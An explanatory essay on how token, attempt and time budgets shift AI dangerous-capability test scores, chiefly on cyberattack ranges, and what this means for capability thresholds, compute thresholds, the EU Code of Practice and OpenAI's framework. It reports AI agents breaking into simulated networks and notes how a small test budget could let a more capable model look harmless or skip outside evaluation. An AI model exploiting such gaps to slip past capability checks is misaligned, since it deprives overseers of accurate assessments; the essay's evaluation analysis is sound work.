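# Setting compute, sampling and attempt budgets in AI capability thresholds

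## Why a capability threshold needs a stated test budget

A capability threshold is a rule that triggers a duty or a ban once an AI system can do a specified thing at a specified level, usually something dangerous such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into computer networks. Many AI companies have adopted such thresholds voluntarily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Regulators have more often based thresholds on training compute, the amount of computation a developer spends on creating a model, because they can measure it before training starts, although it is only a proxy for capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for sorting AI systems into tiers, treats training compute as a coarse indicator whose link to capability changes as training methods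 improve, and gives more weight to direct tests of dangerous capabilities.

Direct tests bring a difficulty of their own, which an invented treaty clause will show:

> No state shall deploy a system that can complete 30% of the tasks in an agreed cyberattack test suite without human help.

Suppose the suite has 100 tasks. In each one, the system must break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden string of characters, so it is clear whether a run succeeded. The drafters have fixed the tasks, the percentage and the role of people, but not how much work the system may do before the testers record a failure. For current AI systems, that limit can determine whether the system meets the threshold.

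### How a model takes a test

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Running a trained model is called inference, and the computation it takes is called inference-time compute, or "test-time compute" in many papers. Every token requires some computation, so the token count is the usual measure of how much compute a run used.

Reasoning models and agents have made runs much longer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer, and developers usually offer a reasoning-effort setting, such as low or high, that controls how much of this text the model produces. Agents are models connected to tools by software called a scaffold, which passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, keeps notes and prompts the model for the next step. On a hacking task, the model might scan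 a machine, read the result, try a password, read the error message and continue like this for hundreds of turns. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long run the scaffold has the model replace the older part of the record with a summary. This lets a single run reach tens of millions of tokens.

An agent could keep working on a task almost indefinitely, so testers set a budget. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists the usual caps as turns, tokens, time or money. When a run hits the cap without success, the testers record a failure. The final score does not distinguish this from a wrong answer, though the run shows only that the model had not succeeded yet.

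### Two laboratories, one model

Suppose two laboratories test the same model under the clause, with the same tasks and scaffold. Laboratory A allows 2 million tokens per attempt and reports a score of 5%. Laboratory B allows 50 million and reports 30%. The state may deploy the model under A's result but not under B's. These figures are AISI's illustration of how a bigger budget could carry a model across a threshold. The scores are hypothetical, but the budgets are realistic, since AISI long capped its cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens per task and has since used 50 million. Neither laboratory has cheated or made a mistake, and both tests fit the wording of the clause.

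Government testers have already measured different scores for the same model, with nothing at stake. In late 2024 the AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Llama-3.1 405B on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore's institute first measured 89.9%, the British 94.8% and the American 96.4%. The teams traced the discrepancy to their token limits and to how their software extracted the answer from the model's text, and Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. The model would have been below a 92% threshold on Singapore's first score and above it on the other two. On a reading test, the American team had the model reason step by step and put extra work into its instructions, and measured a score almost 10 points above the British one.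 To resolve the mathematics discrepancy, these friendly institutes had to share code and logs and read transcripts together, which parties to a treaty dispute may be less willing to do.

Tokens per attempt are only one of the things that the clause leaves to the tester. The others include:

- Reasoning effort. The settings have no common scale. When McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested models from two developers for AISI, "high reasoning effort" meant a setting named "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and one named "high" for OpenAI's.
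- Time. Some published tests stop the clock after a number of hours and others after a number of turns, and a tester has to convert these into tokens before comparing them.
- The number of attempts, and how many of them must succeed. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of five attempts solved it, to rule out lucky one-offs. A laboratory that accepts one success in a hundred will find more tasks within reach.
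- Who picks the best answer. After ten attempts, something has to tell the one that worked from the nine that did not. In the invented suite a program can check for the hidden string. If a person does the sorting, the parties can argue about whether the system worked "without human help".

Even this list is incomplete. In AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, institutes from several countries also varied the instructions, the tools and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that testers should treat the budget, the feedback a model gets and the rules for submitting answers as part of the definition of the measurement. A drafter who sets a percentage without specifying these has therefore written an incomplete standard.

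The budget does not change the result for every model. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had success rates near 100% on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow cyber tests, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Laboratories A and B would both have found those two models over the threshold, and both would clear a model with no hacking ability. They would disagree about models near the threshold. But a developer whose models keep improving will have one there sooner or later, and a state has the most reason to argue over that model.

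### One long attempt or several separate ones

A tester can use extra tokens serially, on one longer attempt, or in parallel, on several attempts that each start from scratch with no knowledge of the others. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that a long attempt gives an agent room to explore and fix its mistakes, while several short ones raise the chance that at least one succeeds. However, an agent that picks a wrong approach early can waste the whole of a long attempt on it. Starting from scratch several times protects against that, but each attempt has to repeat the groundwork, and all of them may be too short to finish the task.

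AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten attempts at 3 million tokens each use the same total as one attempt at 30 million, but on this evidence all ten would have failed. For short questions, splitting the budget across several attempts can work better. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting helped most on benchmarks where the model simply answers a question, and that it helps only once each attempt has enough tokens to make progress.

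The choice between continuing one session and making separate attempts can also change as the budget grows. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares four agent systems at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. At small budgets, several systems gained more from continuing one session than from separate attempts. At the largest budgets, with the results pooled, every system gained more from spending additional tokens on separate attempts. A clause that fixed only the total number of tokens would therefore leave the two laboratories room to disagree, so it has to fix the size of an attempt and the number of attempts separately.

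### What this does to rules based on training compute

For most of the past decade the test budget mattered little, because developers improved their models mainly through larger training runs. Then the computation used to run a model became a source of capability too. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, with a chart showing that accuracy on a difficult mathematics test rose with the computation spent on answering. By December OpenAI had shown its successor, o3, using 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

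Agents took longer to benefit from larger budgets. In the AISI joint exercise, doubling the cap from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes for the two models on the cyber tests. AISI and the security company Irregular say this changed for cyber tasks in November 2025, and that new models have since made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow.

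The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). A US executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold at 10^26, and California's law on advanced AI uses the same figure. These rules work as long as training compute is a fair guide to what a model can do. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) argues that inference-time compute makes it a less reliable guide, because a developer or user can make up for a smaller training run by using more compute when the model runs. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU figure, performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times more inference-time compute.

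The arithmetic comes from an earlier version of the essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), which has a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective size = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A factor of 10,000 is four orders of magnitude, so the example works out at 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or roughly 10^27. The 0.7 is near the middle of the range in the research Ord draws on, where a tenfold increase in inference-time compute is equivalent to somewhere between a threefold and a tenfold increase in training compute. That range would place the example between about 10^26 and 10^28. Even the low end is ten times the EU figure.

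The weak point is the assumption that the exchange rate holds over four orders of magnitude. Ord acknowledges that the gains often plateau after a few orders of magnitude, and that more computation then does nothing until researchers find better methods. Developers have kept extending that range, though, and extra computation can aid misuse without helping on every task. A company serving millions of customers cannot multiply its running costs by 100,000, but somebody who wants a model to do well on a handful of tasks, such as finding information about chemical weapons, perhaps can.

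Ord wrote in the February 2025 version that inference scaling was "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds, but softened this to "complicates" in the October version. The later wording seems right, since the most capable models will probably still be ones with a lot of training, and those models also gain from extra inference. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) similarly concludes that the EU, US and British training-compute thresholds are useful for picking out models to examine but insufficient on their own, after finding that none of them covers inference.

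One remedy would be to count inference-time compute towards the threshold. Forethought's version of the essay raises the objection that existing rules pick out dangerous objects, whereas the amount of inference depends on what somebody does with the object. A capability threshold avoids this objection if it states a test budget. What a system "can" do depends on how much inference someone runs, but "completes 30% of the tasks within 50 million tokens per attempt, one attempt per task" describes the system itself, and two laboratories can check it whatever anyone later does with the model. Ord suggests that regulators could rely more on capability tests "assuming significant inference compute budgets", but nobody can enforce such a rule until it replaces "significant" with a number.

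### Two ways to get the number wrong

If the token budget is too low, the test can miss a dangerous system. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. In a cyberattack suite, those are probably the tasks closest to a serious intrusion, so a model can look harmless because the testers stopped it before it finished them.

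A capability threshold with no limit on attempts produces false alarms. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts can do the task, but only if someone pays for 10,000 attempts and has a way to spot the one that worked. Irregular measures this as cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 an attempt, a model that succeeds 5% of the time costs $200 per success, and one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts costs $100,000. If a hired hacker would do the same job for $5,000, banning the second model adds hardly any safety, and the state loses all the model's other uses.

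Laboratory B's limit of 50 million tokens is not extravagant. AISI's runs at that limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average cost and a 30% success rate, an attacker would pay around $33 per success. Laboratory A is therefore more likely to be in error than Laboratory B.

Whether a price is prohibitive depends on who is paying. AISI points out that malicious actors differ widely in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want results at high budgets, to show what a well-resourced actor could achieve, and at low budgets, to show what nearly anyone could. A budget high enough to produce false alarms about street criminals could still be too low to show what an intelligence service would do. The price also falls over time, so a warning that is false this year may be correct in two years.

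States will also differ over which error they would rather accept. A state that wants to deploy a model will complain that its rivals tested it with a larger budget than any attacker would pay for, and the rivals will reply that the state's own testers stopped their runs too early. Both complaints can be true. The states will find it easier to agree on a budget before there is a particular model to argue about.

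## How far the budget changes the score

A larger budget can add more than ten points to a model's score on one test and almost nothing on another. McFadyen and colleagues showed this in a comparison published in June 2026. They tested six models with the same procedure on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The models were three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They also included AISI's existing data on two cyber tests, which cover a partly different set of models.

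### Seven benchmarks under one procedure

On the five main benchmarks, each attempt had a cap of between 5 million and 30 million tokens. The scaffold summarised the record whenever it passed 130,000 tokens, and a model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Each model made five attempts at every task without feedback and five more with feedback on whether each answer was right. On most of the benchmarks, an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept these methods simple. A team that tailored its software to one benchmark could probably get higher scores from the same models, so the results are a lower limit.

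To measure what the larger budgets added, McFadyen and colleagues needed to know what budget testers usually allow, but 42 of the 61 published sources they checked gave no token limit. Where a source gave a limit in minutes or turns, they looked up how many tokens their own runs had used by that point.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
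| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | Replies to medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

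The gains in points are averages over the six models. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets. TerminalBench's gain of 1.3 points is similar to that of SWE-Bench Pro, a test on which more computation hardly matters. But TerminalBench's enlarged budget was only 1.4 times the usual one, and a tenfold increase at the same rate would add about nine points.

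The shape of the capability curves supports this reading. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if it rises by less than one point per tenfold increase in budget, measured over the final doubling. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, as were all ten at 50 million on AISI's narrow cyber tasks. On HealthBench, all six models' scores had flattened out before 16,000 tokens. A cap of 10 million tokens is therefore hundreds of times more than models benefit from on HealthBench, but too low to find their limit on TerminalBench.

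The mathematics result is uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so each problem is worth more than eight percentage points, and the gain varied between models by about as much as the average gain. Part of that variation is related to the models' age. The two oldest, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the later ones generally kept improving. Newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in budget on TerminalBench and, most clearly, on the cyber tasks. A test with a small budget therefore tends to understate a new model's capability more than an old one's, which is a problem for capability thresholds because the new models are the ones in dispute.

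### Why AISI also reports a much larger gain for software

In July 2026 AISI wrote that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI found gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same two software benchmarks that AISI was describing. A government could cite AISI for either result.

The results differ mainly because they start from different budgets. TerminalBench sets a separate time limit for each task, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, which McFadyen and colleagues convert to roughly 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro's limits of 50 to 250 turns convert to between 473,000 and 16 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measure the gain from the top of each range, while AISI's July figure starts at 1 million tokens, near the bottom of both. Both results can be right if models make most of their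 progress on software between 1 million tokens and the upper end of common practice, because a test that stops at 1 million would miss progress that a test at the upper end already captures.

AISI does not say whether its 25% improvement is in percentage points or relative to the starting score. It is probably relative, because AISI also reports a 22% improvement on Humanity's Last Exam, at up to 5 million tokens, whereas McFadyen and colleagues measured a rise of only 12 points on that test from a much lower starting budget. A relative improvement of 25% would take a model from 48% to 60%, for example.

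A phrase such as "at least twice the budget in common use" would be ambiguous in a threshold. For SWE-Bench Pro, it could mean 1 million tokens or 32 million.

### Hacking tasks

The cyber results are the most relevant to the invented treaty clause, because AISI's narrow cyber suite of 71 tasks closely resembles the one in the clause. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when AISI allowed more than 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. The latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million.

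AISI found that success rates grow roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from AISI's old cap of 2.5 million tokens to its newer one of 50 million takes a little over four doublings. AISI warns that it ran enough attempts to establish the trend but too few to measure the true success rate precisely at any given budget. It also cannot say exactly how much of the gain is due to the models and how much to the scaffold.

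Longer attacks show the same dependence on budget. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, March 2026) reports how seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 performed on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to work through machine by machine. One was "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network, and the other was a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

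Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and Folkerts and colleagues saw no plateau. This improvement required no particular skill from the person running the attack, since only the cap changed. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network also rose, from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. The best single run reached step 22.

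On the industrial system, the models completed few of the seven steps even with a large budget. The most recent ones averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and none completed more than three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also plateaued at a low score on the company network within the 100 million tokens allowed, and McFadyen and colleagues suggest that it has reached a limit of its ability. So extra tokens help a model that is already making progress, and a test at a high budget can provide convincing evidence that a model lacks a capability.

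AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the company network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the company network in three of ten. A laboratory that used AISI's old cap of 2.5 million tokens would have recorded no completed run for either model, because the attack on the company network takes 30 million.

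### The effect on time horizons

Some proposals for capability thresholds use a time horizon instead of a test score. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI estimates these horizons from its narrow cyber suite. To get the task lengths, it timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert guesses for the rest.

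The estimated time horizon depends heavily on the token budget. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million. For the most capable models, it rose from roughly two hours to 14. A rule covering any system with a horizon of at least one working day would therefore apply to the most capable models at the 50-million-token budget but not at the 2.5-million-token budget.

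The 14-hour figure is the less certain of the two. The longest task in the suite, as AISI described it in May, takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more, so the 14-hour horizon comes from extrapolating a fitted curve beyond the longest task. AISI also wrote in May that, without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, its best models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. The July estimate uses a statistical method that handles this better, but the suite still lacks harder tasks. It seems safe to conclude that the true horizon at 50 million tokens is several times the one at 2.5 million, but whether it is ten hours or 20 is much less certain.

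The budget also changes how fast AI seems to be progressing. Among models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller. Over six months, a horizon that doubles every 80 days grows about fivefold, and one that doubles every 45 days grows about sixteenfold. These trends are based on a handful of models and are subject to the same uncertainty about long tasks. Still, a treaty body that used the smaller budget to decide how often to retest would probably wait too long between tests.

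AISI kept the small cap so that it could compare results across several years of models. A cap that holds success rates down leaves room to see differences between models. This is a sensible way to track progress but a poor way to find out whether a model can do something dangerous, and AISI notes that the cap understates what models can do. A drafter who borrows a published time horizon should check whether its budget was chosen to track progress or to test for dangerous capabilities.

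### Programs that take people weeks to write

Budgets have gone much higher in software than in cyber testing. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark that the research organisation built with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. In each task, the agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original program, read the documentation and try its own version on example tests. Its version has to produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests, and Epoch AI keeps about a third of those hidden so that the agent cannot memorise the answers.

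Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a set of bioinformatics tools with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch and METR believe a human engineer would need two to 17 weeks. The best versions failed one obscure test out of 2,001, so strictly speaking the task remains unsolved. Another run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that many software benchmarks stop at $1 to $10 per task. A $10 limit would have ended the gotree run after 4% of its spending, and the tester would have recorded a failure.

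Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the MirrorCode tasks, the best result when Epoch released the benchmark. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Higher spending alone did not close that gap, and AISI points out that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode to make progress that earlier models could not.

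Some of the success may come from memory, since the original programs were probably in the models' training data. Epoch tested for this and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others they did seem to have memorised. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, though Epoch does not rule out that it helped.

Most attempts in the original MirrorCode paper had a budget of 1 billion tokens and no time limit, while those on the public leaderboard have 10 billion tokens and seven days. Epoch warns readers not to compare the two sets of scores, which also come from different selections of tasks.

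### When more computation does not help

There is a reasonable case that all this overstates the importance of the budget. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that additional tokens bring ever smaller gains and that performance levels off after a certain number of tokens. MIRI plotted benchmark scores against tokens used and drew a line through the average score of the ten best models in each band of token use.

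AISI's cyber results support the claim about smaller gains. If each doubling adds the same number of points, going from 10 million tokens to 20 million adds as many points as going from 1 million to 2 million, but costs ten times as much. The disagreement is over the plateau. MIRI's line joins different models at different budgets, so it cannot show what a single model would do with a larger budget. AISI's curves follow the same model as its budget grows, which is better evidence for a test rule. They do show plateaus, but mostly for older models or particular kinds of task.

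Software engineering is the most important kind of task on which a larger budget may add little. Nearly doubling the budget on SWE-Bench Pro added only 0.3 points, and AISI acknowledges that METR's results suggest gains at high token budgets may not continue for all software engineering tasks. McFadyen and colleagues also cite several studies that found little or no benefit from more computation. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on between 10% and 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

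More reasoning can even lower a score. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer. They found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so they built five main tasks of their own, including simple counting questions padded with distracting details, and added 15 sets of safety-related questions. They counted a decline only if accuracy fell by more than two percentage points and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Some of the new tasks met this standard, so the effect is real, but the researchers had to design tasks to produce it.

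The decline may also depend on how developers train a model. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) examines models that answer questions about sound recordings. Without special training, the model's accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for right answers, accuracy fluctuated with no clear benefit from longer reasoning. When the researchers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to 76.5%, and a version with a penalty for overthinking reached 77.1%. That version did best with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, a very different scale from an agent that spends 50 million tokens breaking into a network. Still, the results suggest that a decline seen in one model may disappear from the next.

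Reasoning longer before an answer is different from working longer on a task. McFadyen and colleagues limited their models to 16,000 reasoning tokens per step because other researchers had reported that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam peaks at about that level. Yet scores on the same exam kept rising well past 64,000 total tokens as models submitted new answers. If turning up the reasoning setting doesn't improve a score, a tester therefore can't conclude that the model has reached its limit.

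McFadyen and colleagues count an attempt as a success once the model submits a right answer, whatever it does next, so their curves can never go down. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct answer kept it. The main curves therefore show what a user could get if they can recognise a right answer on sight, which some users cannot do.

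Long reasoning may worsen a model's results, and an attacker who does better with shorter runs will use them. Testers assessing a capability threshold should therefore try several budgets up to the cap and count the best result, instead of running every attempt at the maximum and assuming that this shows the model at its most capable.

### Whether the model can check its own work

AISI's explanation for the differences is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its work and recover from mistakes. Someone attacking a computer quickly finds out whether a password works, and a programmer can run the program. A model that has written a reply to a patient has no comparable way to find out whether a doctor would approve of it, so more tokens do little except let it revise the reply.

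Comparing runs with and without feedback gives some support to this. On FrontierMath, the larger budget added 11.9 points when the software told models whether they were right and 11.4 when it did not. The models could test their own answers on those problems by writing and running code. On Humanity's Last Exam, where they had no tools, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Feedback helps a model that cannot check its own answers, and the rules for giving it belong with the rules on repeated submissions.

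This explanation does not fit SWE-Bench Pro, where agents can also run code but the extra tokens made almost no difference. One reason is presumably that 16 million tokens was already enough for most of the tasks the models could solve. Another is that running a program does not show an agent whether it will pass tests the agent has not seen. Of the runs without feedback, 92% ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and only 8% because it ran out of tokens. A larger budget is unlikely to help a model that has stopped changing its answer.

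The same statistic weakens the HealthBench result. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt when a second model judged that three or more answers in a row were equivalent, which happened in at least 99.5% of HealthBench attempts. Hardly any attempts came near the cap of 10 million tokens. The flat curve is good evidence that these models, in this scaffold, soon ran out of new things to try, but much weaker evidence about what 10 million tokens of real work on a medical question would produce. McFadyen and colleagues leave open whether the models lacked the knowledge, the grading could not register further improvement or the scaffold was a poor fit. On TerminalBench, by contrast, about a third of the runs without feedback hit the token limit, so a larger budget could have changed their results.

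In any disputed result, a tester can check why the failed attempts ended. If most hit the spending cap, the score is probably too low. If most ended because the agent gave up or repeated itself, raising the cap will do little, though a better scaffold might still help.

A budget chosen for hacking should therefore also not be copied into a rule on another risk, such as biological weapons. If the test is a set of written questions about laboratory work, a model cannot try out its answers, and the score may level off after a few thousand tokens. If the test gives the model design software and a simulator that scores each attempt, the score could respond to the budget much more as it does in a cyber test. The drafter would have to measure how the score changes with the budget for each test suite.

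### Models released since September 2026

Most of the measurements above come from models that are now several generations old, and some of the room for improvement they showed is gone. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath. A larger budget could add at most 2.4 points to that score, so the 12-point effect, the largest in the table, had mostly disappeared within three months of its publication.

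On harder tests, models still score well below the maximum. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on 226 challenges against real software and hardware, with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July. Its successful runs also cost substantially less at the same price per token. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category. Irregular gives only one score for each model, so readers cannot tell whether a larger budget would let GPT-6 Astra solve any of the remaining 140 challenges.

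AISI's newest cyber range, Zero Energy, is a better guide to how much the budget matters for current models. It simulates the network of a research company with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the range in every run that finished, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a configuration error gave all three models more initial access than AISI had intended.

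The two perfect scores still depend on the budget. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's earlier tests at 50 million tokens never cost more than $60 a run. With a limit of $100, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes would have become failures. With a limit of $200, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in most runs and GPT-6 Astra would have failed in most, although both can do the task.

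These figures also show that newer models can reach the same score on a smaller budget. GPT-6.2 Astra did the same job for about 40% of what its predecessor spent, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. McFadyen and colleagues had found a weaker version of this trend in older models. On four of six benchmarks, newer generations used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve.

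GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret than the two successes. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A state that wanted to deploy GPT-5.6 Sol under the treaty could cite its score of zero on the hardest cyber test AISI has built, and a rival could respond with AISI's caveat.

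## What existing rules and company frameworks say about test budgets

AI developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a way of complying with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, refers to inference-time compute several times but never gives a figure for it.

### The EU Code of Practice

In a recital of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, signatories recognise that a risk assessment should cover the computing resources available when a model runs, as far as a developer can foresee them. In an appendix on model evaluations, they commit to elicitation (the effort testers make to get a model's best performance) that is at least state of the art, and the first technique listed as an example is adapting test-time compute. At a minimum, they have to match the elicitation capabilities of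 the "misuse actors" in their risk scenarios and the conditions in which they expect people to use the model, such as its tools and scaffolding.

Since signatories write the risk scenarios themselves, each developer in effect chooses its own adversary. A company can justify a smaller test budget if it imagines a lone amateur rather than a criminal gang. When developers plan how to protect a model from theft, the Code requires them to consider a group comparable to ten experienced security professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend. AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, and at that price €1 million would buy roughly 100,000 attempts. But signatories do not have to assume the same attackers when they test what the model can do.

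The rules on testers' resources are similar. Evaluation teams should get "adequate compute budgets", enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, as well as engineers to find the bugs and refusals that can make a model look less capable than it is. The only number is for time. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, though this is an example and not a minimum. Twenty business days is about four weeks, so a tester could just fit in a run like Epoch's 19-day attempt on MirrorCode, with nine days left to prepare it and analyse the result.

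This vagueness can reasonably be defended, because the usual token limits of July 2025 would have been out of date within months if the drafters had written them into the Code. That November, AISI and Irregular saw cyber agents start to make good use of much larger budgets. The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond best practice, so the standard rises as testers publish better methods. A developer that capped its cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens today would struggle to call them state of the art. It would be less sure whether 50 million was enough, and would find out only if the EU's AI Office disagreed.

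The AI Office should at least be able to see what budget a developer used. Signatories send it a report describing how they ran each evaluation, how they elicited the model's capabilities and what resources the testers had. They also include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Five samples may be too few to reveal runs that were cut off. If a third of the runs hit the token limit, there is a 13% chance that none of them appears in the sample, and if one run in 20 hit the limit, the chance is 77%. An adjudicator would do better to ask for a count of all runs by how they ended.

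The Code is more specific about retesting. Signatories must update their report when something materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable, and the Code's examples include a material change in capability through an "increase in inference compute". If the developer makes the change deliberately and plans to release it, it must do the new assessment before the release. Signatories must also update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They can use inference compute to decide when to run additional, lighter tests during development, which need not meet the appendix's standards for elicitation.

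Signatories must also allow a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and consider that their tests may not have shown the model's full ability. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. In a cyber test, the difference in results between a budget of 2.5 million tokens and one of 50 million could be larger than any margin a developer would choose by intuition.

Under one exemption, a small test budget could let a more capable model avoid outside evaluation. A developer does not need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already cleared, and one condition is that the new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gain more from extra tokens, so two models could tie on a lightweight benchmark and differ widely in capability at 50 million tokens. The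 developer must also allow for measurement error and know of no other difference that materially raises the risk. A developer whose capability curves showed the gap could therefore not honestly use the exemption, though one that had never plotted them perhaps could.

The official *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose drafting was led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

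### OpenAI's thresholds

Signatories to the Code must write a safety framework, as must large developers under California's law on advanced AI. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both. The framework's tiers for cyber risk contain no test budget either. According to the framework, OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

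The top cyber tier repeats the wording of an older document that OpenAI wrote to govern itself, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). There, a model with access to tools reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- Without human intervention, it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems that are in actual use. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.
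- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when somebody gives it only a high-level goal.

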